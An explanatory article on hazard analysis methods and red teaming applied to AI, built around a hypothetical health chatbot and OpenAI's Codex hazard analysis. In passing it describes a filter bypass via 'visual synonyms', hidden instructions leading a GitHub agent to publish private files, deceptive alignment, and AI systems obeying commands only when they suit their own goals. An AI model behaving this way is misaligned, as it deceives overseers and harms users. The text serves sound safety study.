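# Hazard analysis and red teaming in AI safety: how they work, what they catch and what they fail to foresee

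## What are hazard analysis and red teaming, and where do they fit in a safety process?

Hazard analysis and red teaming are methods of finding out how a system could cause harm before it does. People doing a hazard analysis list the outcomes that nobody affected would accept, reason on paper about how the system could cause them, and choose measures to prevent them. People doing red teaming attack the actual system, or try in other ways to make it misbehave, and record what happens. Both methods are much older than the AI companies that now use them before releasing a model.

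### The terms, with one chatbot as the example

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for health advice. Its intended use is to help adults understand a symptom or a medicine and decide whether to see a doctor. Foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that the company can expect, either from ordinary human behaviour or from familiar kinds of attacker. For example, a parent will ask about a dose for a child, and somebody will try to read other users' conversations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

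A loss is an outcome that the people affected will not accept. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a hazard-analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), counts death, injury, damaged property, a leak of sensitive information and a ruined reputation as losses. The people with a stake in the system decide which losses matter. For the chatbot, losses might include an injured patient, stolen health records and, less obviously, consistently worse advice for people who write poor English.

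A hazard precedes a loss. It is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. "The chatbot states a dose above the safe maximum for the patient" is a hazard. Usually this would cause no harm, because the user would check the packet or a pharmacist would object. In the worst case, the user is alone at night with a full bottle and follows the advice. Separating hazards from losses helps engineers focus on what they can control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't choose the wind direction but can influence whether the plant releases radioactive material. Likewise, the chatbot company can't control what is in a family's medicine cabinet, but it can influence the chatbot's answer. Leveson and Thomas also exclude any state that the system needs for its normal work, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, and neither is "the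 chatbot discusses medicines".

Many engineers use the word "hazard" more loosely. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) contrasts the STPA definition with the traditional one, a potential source of harm that typically arises when a component fails. The traditional definition fits a language model badly, because the chatbot can state a dangerous dose without any component failing.

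Risk combines how severe a loss would be with how likely it is. For example, suppose users ask a million questions about doses in a year, one answer in 10,000 is dangerously high, and one in 50 of those answers leads somebody to take the dose. The expected number of overdoses is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 = 2 a year. If the company adds a filter that catches nine in ten of the dangerous answers, the expected number falls to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The filter is a safeguard, which is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as trained refusals, limits on who may use the system, or monitoring. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk.

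A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, with what means, against what, and by which route. For the chatbot, one threat model might be that a thief with an ordinary account types instructions that trick it into showing other people's health records. The harm can also be accidental. For example, a parent might type "she weighs 40", meaning pounds, and the chatbot might read the figure as kilograms and calculate 2.2 times the correct dose. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) put the idea to testers as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

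### Missiles, war games and computer break-ins

Formal safety engineering mostly dates from the years after the Second World War. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, describes how the nuclear, civil aviation, chemical and missile industries each developed their own version because they faced different problems. Engineers on the early American intercontinental missiles were each responsible for the reliability of their own part, with nobody responsible for how the parts behaved together. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet entering service. The air force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, which could not explain these explosions because the missiles had no pilots.

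Its next missile, Minuteman, was the first weapon system with a formal safety programme written into the contract. That programme produced the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, credits the idea to a Bell Telephone Laboratories study of September 1962. Leveson thinks such tools suited the electromechanical systems of their day but suit software much less well. She gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999 even though every component met its specification. The landing software mistook a spurious signal from the legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Leveson developed STPA to address accidents of this kind. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reports that analysts have only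 recently started to apply it to the most advanced AI systems.

Red teaming grew out of war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts its history with the tabletop exercises of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. Accounts of the name differ, and both *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) derive the colour from the Soviet Union without mentioning Prussia. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified computer systems as an intruder would, and commercial "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s.

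AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from computer security and broadened it. A chatbot's red team may still look for ways to steal data, but it may also try to provoke wrong or offensive answers, which need not involve an intruder. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, also defined the term broadly. The definition, as quoted by Ahmad and colleagues, covers discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse.

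### The order of the work

Standards for risk management cut the process into stages in slightly different ways. The sequence below is a simple version for the health chatbot.

The company begins by describing what the system is for, who will use it, what it connects to, and where the company's responsibility stops. Responsibility is hard to define if the company rents its language model from another developer. Ziosi and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to divide the duties between the two, and that harm can be missed where their products join. By the end, the company needs a list of uses, including foreseeable misuses, because the search for hazards can only cover uses that somebody has written down.

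Using that list, the analysts name the losses and then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping to about seven to ten hazards for the whole system, since gaps are hard to spot in a long list, and noting which losses each hazard could cause. The analysts then rewrite each hazard as a rule that engineers can enforce and testers can try to break. For example, "the chatbot states a dose above the safe maximum" becomes "the chatbot must not state a dose above the safe maximum".

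The next step is to rank the hazards so that the worst get attention first. According to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to US defence procurement, engineers working under the military standard MIL-STD-882E give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. Leveson is wary of the probabilities because there are usually no data behind them early in a design, and she thinks estimates that leave out design errors and bad management breed complacency. She argues that engineers who know enough about a design error to give it a probability should remove it instead. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she goes further and defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety rules. Her scepticism about the numbers seems right for a new chatbot, but the company still has to decide what to fix first, which is hard to do without a rough judgement of likelihood.

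The ranked list then guides the choice of safeguards. The military standard ranks eliminating a hazard above reducing its risk. Eliminating the overdose hazard would mean having the chatbot never state a dose and send people to the leaflet instead. If the company thinks that makes the product useless, it can reduce the risk by having the chatbot ask for the unit of weight and check each dose against a table. Leveson estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant design decisions in the early stages, before detailed design. It is unclear how far that figure applies to a trained model, but a company that has already advertised instant dosing advice has given up the simplest fix, which is to leave doses out.

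Red teamers test whether each safeguard works as claimed, for example whether the table check stops every excessive dose. They need the threat models, an account of the safeguards and access to a suitable version of the system. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the version affects what a test can show. Testing a model without its safeguards reveals the underlying danger, while testing the finished product reveals what still gets through. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) adds that the organisers should decide beforehand what will count as success. The testers deliver a record of what they typed, how the system responded and how serious they think each problem was. Somebody then has to fix the problems and check that the fixes have not caused new ones. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without this follow-up merely performative. They also think it should begin earlier, while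 the project is still an idea, so that the red team can ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

Managers now compare the residual risk with a limit they set in advance, and decide whether to release the chatbot, delay it, restrict it or send it back for more work. Some industries have firm limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model must have particular safeguards.

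A release depends on assumptions, and monitoring is meant to detect when one of them stops being true. Leveson describes the Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded during a restart in 2014. Tests had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similarly, when the chatbot company's supplier swaps in a new model or a drug maker changes the strength of a syrup, the company has to reopen its hazard list and repeat the steps that follow.

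### Reasoning backward and reasoning forward

The fault tree shows the logic of hazard analysis most clearly. Boeing's engineers put "inadvertent launch" at the top and found three ways it could happen: a fault could set off the normal launch sequence, random failures could open the silo and ignite the engine without the sequence running, or a fault could start the sequence partway through after random failures had done the earlier steps. They then broke each of these down until they reached equipment whose failure rates they could support with evidence. An analyst of the chatbot would put "child takes an overdose" at the top. That would require the chatbot to state too high a dose, the parent to follow it and nobody to step in. The chatbot could state too high a dose because of a mistaken unit, an outdated table or a syrup of unusual strength. Analysts can do all this before the chatbot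 exists, and they can find causes that nobody has seen in practice.

A red teamer works in the opposite direction from a hazard analyst. She first tries an input, such as "my daughter weighs 40, how much can I give her?", and then considers what harm the answer could do. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get round its defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of something harmless that looks like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. An analyst might have thought of that trick, but could not have known whether it worked without testing it. Analysts can also turn their causal scenarios into test cases, and a surprising test result can add a hazard to their list.

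### Benchmarks and capability evaluations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a fixed way to score the answers, which lets people compare models or successive versions of one model. A health chatbot could score 95 percent on a thousand medical exam questions that all state their units and still confuse pounds with kilograms when a user leaves the unit out. Red teamers, by contrast, can adapt each question to the previous answer. Ahmad and colleagues find human testing most useful where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet has enough experience to design one. Red teaming findings can later become a benchmark. Once a tester has caught the confusion over units, the company can write 500 variations of the question and run them on every new version.

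A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can calculate a dose from a patient's weight. Both a careful parent and a poisoner could use that skill, so the result doesn't establish who would use it, for what, or what would stop them. Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds for the same reason, arguing that they mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the context that determines how likely it is. In practice, people blur the line between capability evaluation and red teaming. OpenAI had outside scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and counts that work as red teaming, although by the definitions used here it is largely a capability evaluation done by hand.

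### What counts as anticipating a harm

A method anticipates a harm if it identifies the harm early enough and specifically enough for someone to act on it. "The chatbot may give bad medical advice" is too vague, because an engineer couldn't tell from it what to change. "The chatbot may mistake pounds for kilograms and more than double a child's dose" is specific enough, provided it arrives while there is still time to add a question about units. A method can pass this test even if the organisation ignores its warning. Leveson writes that before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, the company's own audits had identified serious risks, but no intervention followed.

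A hazard analysis can produce hundreds of findings and still miss an important one. Leveson also describes a fertiliser plant where, before it opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP, a traditional study that looks for the consequences of departures from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions, but none dealt with the need to cut off a seal-gas supply valve when one of the plant's units tripped. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

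## How is a hazard analysis of an AI system carried out?

Where analysts begin a search for hazards largely determines what they find. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they begin with the parts of the system, and in a HAZOP study, with the purpose of each step. In fault-tree analysis, they begin with the accident. In STPA, they also begin with what they want to prevent, but they then concentrate on the commands that should keep the system safe.

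To compare the techniques, suppose the health chatbot is also meant to hand the conversation over to a human counsellor if a user seems to be in immediate danger, for instance after an overdose. The company employs a few counsellors, who work in shifts around the clock.

### FMEA and its scores

FMEA is probably the oldest of these techniques. *An STPA Primer* (2013) dates most traditional hazard analysis to the 1960s and FMEA to earlier. In the procedure described in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), the team first breaks down what the system has to do. For each component, it then lists the ways the component could fail to do its job, the causes of each failure, and the effects nearby and on the whole system.

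One component of the chatbot might be a classifier, a small program that reads each message and flags users in danger. It could fail by missing a message from somebody who has taken an overdose, perhaps because the message contains slang that was not in the classifier's training data. The immediate effect is that the chatbot replies as it would to any other message. The effect on the whole system is that nobody helps the user, who may die.

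The team then gives the failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence how often the failure happens, and detection how hard it is to notice in time, so a high detection score is bad news. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Teams usually work from a table that defines each score. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses a scale for radiotherapy in which an occurrence score of 1 means a failure in 0.01 percent of cases. The report cautions that the scores are ranks that experts assign, not measurements of risk. Multiplying them is therefore doubtful, because a severity of 10 isn't necessarily two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4.

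Suppose the team scores the missed overdose at 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives 10 × 3 × 4 = 120. The same table includes out-of-date pharmacy opening hours. The harm is only a wasted trip, but the mistake is fairly common and hard to spot, so it scores 4 × 5 × 6 = 120. The two failures get the same number, although only the missed overdose could kill somebody. Quality Digest (2020) gives a similar pair from manufacturing, and notes that the older car-industry method partly addressed the problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its number. But that rule doesn't cover a failure that causes serious injury and scores 8 × 3 × 5 = 120.

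The car industry's handbook no longer multiplies the three scores into one number. AIAG (2019), an American industry body, announced a new edition, written jointly with its German counterpart VDA, that replaces the number with a rating called Action Priority. VDA QMC (2023), the German association's quality centre, describes the same change. Teams look up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection, and read off a high, medium or low priority. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from a software vendor, explains that for a high-priority item the team must either recommend an action or document why the existing controls are acceptable. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, also introduced the method. Teams using Action Priority still have to guess how often the classifier will miss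 an overdose before anybody has used it.

The guessing gets harder when the "part" is abstract. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates FMEA for AI by treating a model's alignment training, such as learning from human feedback, as the component. The failure is "deceptive alignment", in which the model only appears to share its developers' aims, and it occurs because training rewards answers that trick the human reviewers. In a version that ranks failures, the paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero". Although this states the worry clearly, "low but non-zero" covers almost any probability, so the extreme ranking comes almost entirely from the severity.

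### HAZOP guide words and fault trees

A HAZOP team takes one step of a process at a time, writes down what the designers intend to happen, and uses guide words to imagine what could happen instead. The usual words include "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of", "other than", "early" and "late". Working through them makes it harder for a team to stop at the first problem it thinks of. For the chatbot, one step might be "the conversation goes to the counsellor on duty". "No" could mean that the conversation never arrives, and "more" that three conversations arrive at once. "Part of" could mean that the counsellor gets the latest message but not the earlier one in which the user gave her address, and "other than" that the conversation goes to the billing department.

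In a fault tree, the analyst joins the causes of the event at the top with AND gates, where every cause has to occur, or OR gates, where any one is enough. Suppose a user in danger gets no help if no counsellor is free and the chatbot fails to show an emergency number. If these failures occur independently, in 4 percent and 1 percent of cases, the probability of both is 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000. If either failure were enough, the probability would be 1 − 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.0496, or almost 5 percent. The first estimate is wrong if the failures are not independent. If the counsellor queue and the emergency message both run on a server that is down 0.2 percent of the time, the outages alone leave 20 in 10,000 users without help, five times the original estimate.

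### STPA: losses, hazards and the control structure

In STPA, analysts treat safety as a control problem. A person or a program gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it, and accidents happen when the commands do not keep the process within safe limits. *An STPA Primer* criticizes FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees for tracing accidents to chains of failures or deviations, which does not fit accidents such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

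The analysis has four steps. The first is to define the losses and hazards. For the hand-over, two losses are enough: a user dies or is injured (L-1), and someone learns what a user disclosed in confidence (L-2). The hazards are that a user in immediate danger has no contact with anyone able to help (H-1, which can lead to L-1) and that a crisis conversation is open to someone with no right to read it (H-2, which can lead to L-2). Leveson and Thomas also write rules for when prevention fails. One here might be that if a user in danger has no human contact, the system must detect this within a minute and offer another way to get help. They advise against naming a particular solution, such as an automatic phone call, this early, because the team could overlook better ones.

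The analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the most authority at the top. In the chatbot's diagram, the company's safety managers are at the top because they decide how readily the chatbot hands conversations over to counsellors and how many counsellors work each shift. Below them are the counsellors, who can take over a conversation, give it back to the chatbot or call an ambulance. Next is the chatbot, which can hand over a conversation, suspend its own replies or show an emergency number, and at the bottom is the conversation with the user. Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show feedback, such as the user's messages, a signal that a transfer has gone through, and a weekly report to the managers. The user can ignore any command, and Leveson and Thomas stress that control doesn't guarantee obedience.

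Each controller also acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. A counsellor's process model is in her head, while the chatbot's consists of the conversation so far and any signals from other software. Analysts can use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. For example, if the chatbot has to stay with the user until a counsellor joins, it needs a signal that a counsellor has joined. If the diagram has no arrow for that signal, the analysts have already found a gap.

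### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts ask how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The command could be missing when it is needed, or cause harm when given. It could come too early, too late or in the wrong order. A command that lasts for some time could also stop too soon or go on too long. Applying these four categories to the hand-over produces entries such as the following.

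| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The chatbot does not hand over when a user has taken an overdose | H-1 |
| Harmful when given | The chatbot hands over people who are not in danger when only one counsellor is free | H-1, for the next user in danger |
| Harmful when given | The chatbot hands over a crisis conversation to ordinary customer service | H-1, H-2 |
| Wrong time | The chatbot completes a ten-question checklist before handing over a user who is losing consciousness | H-1 |
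| Wrong duration | The chatbot keeps its replies suspended when no counsellor has joined | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | A counsellor leaves the conversation when the ambulance has not yet reached the user | H-1 |

Each entry gives the real circumstances that make the command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas would object to "the chatbot does not hand over because the classifier missed the message", since the analysis looks for causes in the next step. They would also keep the entry about missing hand-overs even if every page of the website carried an emergency number, because the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the user doesn't see the number. The analysts then turn each entry into a rule for the controller, just as they turn each hazard into a rule for the whole system.

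Even if the four kinds are provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas say, the table can still be incomplete. If the analysts forget that a counsellor can hand a conversation back to the chatbot, no entry will cover handing it back too early.

### One loss scenario in full

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas look for four kinds of cause: the controller breaks down, its decision rules are flawed, another controller gives it a bad command, or its process model is wrong. If the process model is wrong, the analysts also have to explain why feedback didn't correct it. In the following scenario, the chatbot keeps its replies suspended when no counsellor has joined.

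At two o'clock on a Sunday morning, a user writes that she has taken an overdose. The classifier flags the message and the chatbot hands over the conversation within a second, as it should. The queue software replies "transfer accepted", meaning that the conversation is stored in the queue, but the chatbot's programmers thought this meant that a counsellor had picked it up. The chatbot therefore stops replying, which the company designed it to do so that users would not get messages from two sources at once. The only counsellor on duty is busy with somebody else for the next 25 minutes. The user writes twice more, gets no answer and closes the window. Nobody reaches her and she dies. The managers' weekly report shows that the system accepted every transfer, so nobody looks for a problem.

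Each program here worked as its programmers intended, so a team looking for broken parts could easily miss the scenario. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with an aircraft's automatic brakes. Wheel-speed readings can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the brake controller may then fail to brake, as it would if the aircraft had already stopped.

The scenario leads to specific changes. The queue software should send a separate signal when a counsellor types her first message, the chatbot should keep talking to the user until then, and the managers' report should show how long users wait for a human reply. A red team can also test the scenario by sending an urgent message when every counsellor is busy and checking what the user gets.

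The analysts also have to look for cases in which a controller gives the right command but it has no effect. For example, a counsellor might send an ambulance at once, but to the user's old address because her account still lists it.

### The same example with an adversary

To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask in the fourth step whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter, block or read the commands and the feedback. In the hand-over, an abusive partner might pick up the user's phone and write "I'm fine, that was a joke", so that the chatbot cancels the transfer. A vandal might open 20 accounts and send invented emergencies until no counsellor is free. A more capable attacker could fake the signal that a counsellor has joined, which would silence the chatbot, or pose as the counsellor and read what the user writes.

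Much of the earlier analysis still applies, but the team has new causes to consider. The losses, the hazards and the diagram are the same, and most of these attacks produce unsafe control actions already in the table. The vandal, for instance, makes the chatbot hand over people who are not in danger.

The probabilities, however, mean much less when someone causes the failure deliberately. Suppose the queue overflows when 20 people ask for help within ten minutes, and the company estimates from its records that this happens by chance once in five years. The vandal can make it happen on any night, including one with only one counsellor on duty. Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree also stops working, because an attacker who needs two safeguards to fail will work on both. Asking what the attack requires is more useful. Here it takes 20 free accounts and a short script, which many people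 could manage.

Estimating probabilities can still help where there is a long record of attacks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* mentions that SaferAI, a research organisation, has modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks by assigning a probability to each step. SaferAI could draw on a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and decades of threat intelligence. There is no comparable record of people attacking counselling queues through chatbots, so a company analysing that risk would have to make up most of its figures.

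Some of the safeguards also have to change. A separate signal when a counsellor joins is enough to clear up a misunderstanding between two groups of programmers, but a forger could imitate it, so it now needs authentication. Authentication would not stop the abusive partner, who is using the user's own phone and account. The company could refuse to cancel any transfer until a counsellor has spoken to the user, but people who raised the alarm by mistake would then take up counsellors' time too.

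### Published analyses of AI systems

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) made an early case for applying STPA to language models. His example was a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. He argued that general advice on AI safety was abundant, but that teams still had to work out which of it applied to their own systems.

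In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examined how people could lose control of an AI system. They analysed a very simple control loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system already in use, and asked how the AI could cause trouble at each part of the loop. Their table links causes of lost control to characteristics of AI. For example, operators may not correct a system they have come to depend on, or may be too slow to correct one that processes information much faster than they do. Another row concerns a system with goals of its own that complies with commands only when they suit those goals. Safety staff can use the rows much like HAZOP guide words when they write loss scenarios for their own systems.

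Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in online chats. In one scenario, the agency decides to look for new terms, but testing and approval take so long that the plotters have changed their vocabulary again. In another, the agent finds better signs of a plot than the terms it was given. The staff notice that it is ignoring some of those terms and force it to use them, which makes the agency more likely to miss an attack. I would not have expected a correction by human overseers to appear as a cause of danger, and the focus on mistaken process models makes this sort of finding easier.

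Barrett and colleagues invented the agency in this trial and applied their own table to it, so the result doesn't show whether other analysts would have missed these scenarios without the table. They did not compare their framework with others and do not claim that it is the best. They also left out systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, people who deliberately undermine the controls, and the managers and regulators above the human controllers.

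*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examines those upper layers. It analyzes a generic AI developer, pieced together from public documents, that uses a coding agent inside the company. The researchers first read developers' published safety frameworks as if they were early design documents, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents don't name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict the agent, or anyone responsible for reporting incidents. They also give one controller the power to widen a deployment, but none the power to narrow it. The researchers note that such people may exist without appearing in public documents. Their STPA defined eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. They also found that a sound command can fail because monitoring is slow. A coding agent can do a great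 deal during the 30-minute delay described in the public record.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) went further towards rules that engineers can enforce. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, they analysed an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. The researchers listed what each affected person would value, such as privacy, and defined a loss for each value. From the losses they derived precise rules, for example that an email must not contain information that is private from its recipient. A separate program would check every action against the rules before the agent could carry it out.

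They tested this idea in a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. The checking software quickly found ways for private information to leak when the rules were absent, but found none among the sequences of actions it searched when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. But the researchers had not yet built the program for a real agent, and the guarantee depends on correct labels, so the rule will not stop the email if nothing marks the appointment as private.

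*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The hazards include a call to the model that leaves no record, a report released with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. These hazards matter because STPA takes a lot of labour, which gives companies a reason to automate it.

Researchers have also applied STPA to losses other than physical injury. *E-LENS* (2025) uses it for AI ethics, with loss of fairness as one example. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) adapts it to psychological hazards and adds a risk rating for each loss scenario.

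### What the techniques take for granted

An FMEA team needs a list of parts and has to know what each is for. It can get this for the chatbot's queue software but not for the language model, which has no separate part for doses or for crises and produces right and wrong answers by the same calculation. The team could treat the whole model as one part that sometimes "gives a wrong answer", but the engineers would learn nothing new from this.

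HAZOP has a similar problem, because a team can only look for departures from a stated intention. The designers can state one for the transfer to a counsellor, but not for a message well into a conversation that could be about anything. A fault tree needs a definite event at the top, and failure rates if the analyst wants a probability. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejects fault trees for its subject partly because people might lose control gradually, without a single event that triggers the loss.

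STPA works better for a model whose workings nobody understands, because analysts can ask what happens if the chatbot fails to hand over even if they don't know why it would. But they still need to know which commands exist and who gives them. That is easy for a chatbot with three commands and much harder for a general-purpose agent with a browser, an email account and the ability to run code. Steps that are harmless separately may also cause harm in combination. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. They limit their method to agents with one narrow task because a general-purpose agent's wide scope makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements.

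The diagram also has to stay accurate long enough to be useful, and a seemingly minor change to the system can make it outdated. If the company lets the chatbot write a summary for the counsellor, the counsellor then judges the urgency of a case partly from that summary, so the chatbot influences the person who is supposed to oversee it. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI system can be both a controller and the thing under control. The analysts would have to redraw the diagram and go through the commands again, and a second team might draw it differently from the first.

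This problem is hardest for the developer of the underlying model, whose customers may include clinics, schools and banks, each with its own commands, staff and feedback. The developer can analyse its own release process and a few typical products, but it lacks details that only the customer knows, such as how many counsellors the health company has on duty at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

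## What did OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex foresee?

OpenAI had the same difficulty with Codex, a language model that writes computer code. Other companies could build on Codex through an API, which let their software send requests to the model, and OpenAI couldn't know everything they would make. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for hazards anyway. Codex is long out of date, so readers can now compare some of the analysis with what happened.

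### Capabilities first

A traditional hazard analysis assumes that engineers know roughly what their system can do and how it fails. Khlaaf and colleagues thought nobody knew this about a model like Codex, so they evaluated Codex's capabilities before rating any hazards. They gave it descriptions of programs and made the descriptions harder in two ways. Some were more abstract, giving a system's purpose without explaining how to build it. Others needed more complicated reasoning, such as tracking several variables or coordinating processes that run at the same time. An expert then had to interpret the results by hand.

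Codex could handle two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, especially if the request was unusual. It never correctly coordinated simultaneous processes. It was much better at routine machine-learning code because it had seen many examples. It did best when the whole problem fit in one function or module. The requirements for a system like an aircraft were far beyond it. Khlaaf and colleagues used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

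OpenAI's analysis covered hazards in six areas: the applications people might build, the model's alignment with what users want, the design of the product, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. OpenAI also defined four losses for language models in general: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences.

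### From a rating to a decision

Each hazard gets a number for severity, from catastrophic (1) to minor (4), and a letter for probability, from frequent (A) to improbable (E). The letters follow the US military standard. For example, a rating of 2B means "critical and probable". The Hazard Risk Index maps each of the 20 possible ratings to one of four decisions.

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
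|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Accept with review |
| Critical (2) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Accept with review |
| Major (3) | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Accept with review | Accept with review |
| Minor (4) | Accept with review | Accept with review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

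Unlike the older form of FMEA, this method doesn't require multiplying ranks, but it still treats some very different hazards alike. For example, a frequent nuisance (4A) and an improbable catastrophe (1E) lead to the same decision.

Khlaaf and colleagues published three simplified rows of their analysis. In the first, on safety-critical systems, someone gives Codex a general description of a weapon or an aircraft, and Codex writes part of the software, making it easier for a hostile group to build something that kills people. They rated this hazard 1E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Two controls, a limit on the number of requests and a limit on writing helper functions (small functions that a larger program calls), changed the rating to 3E.

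Both ratings fall in the "accept with review" class, so the controls did not change the decision. Khlaaf and colleagues unexpectedly lowered the severity, and they don't explain why. A limit on requests might slow down somebody building a weapon, but it's hard to see how it would make the finished weapon less deadly.

In the second row, on biased code, a programmer uses Codex to write software that classifies people by gender, Codex suggests code that allows only two genders, and the application misgenders some of its users. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 2B, partly because the harm would fall mostly on particular groups. The controls include rules on who may use Codex and for what, more careful selection of training data, and blocking some suggestions. Elsewhere in the paper, they propose that Codex shouldn't complete "f" as "female", but could reasonably do so once the user has typed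 "fem".

In the third row, a programmer working with Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, enters code that contains a bug. Even if the bug is subtle and accidental, Copilot continues with more faulty code, and the finished program exposes its users' data. This hazard was also rated 2B. The controls were automatic checks for security flaws, extra training and documentation of the model's limits.

The controls were supposed to lower the rating from 2B to 2C for both biased code and buggy code. That one-step drop in probability changes the response from "stop and fix" to a decision by upper management, so it matters whether the controls work. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that it was still an open question how far each control lowers a rating. For both hazards, they listed red teaming as one way to check the controls.

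The red team tries to disprove the hazard analysts' claim that buggy suggestions will be occasional once the controls are on. For example, testers could put the same security flaw into 100 unfinished programs, ask Codex to continue each one with and without the controls, and count how often it repeats the flaw in each case. If the count fell only from 40 to 38, managers would have no good reason to accept the 2C rating.

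In the row on safety-critical systems, the rating depended on what Codex was unable to do, so the check was to keep evaluating its capabilities. The row doesn't mention red teaming.

### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published on 3 March 2022, looks back on almost two years of giving outsiders access to its models. It mainly concerns GPT-3, a general-purpose text model that OpenAI had opened to developers in June 2020. It acknowledges that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

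OpenAI's staff had paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion, often by deception. They had designed their rules and detection systems around risks they expected, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex. They later stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

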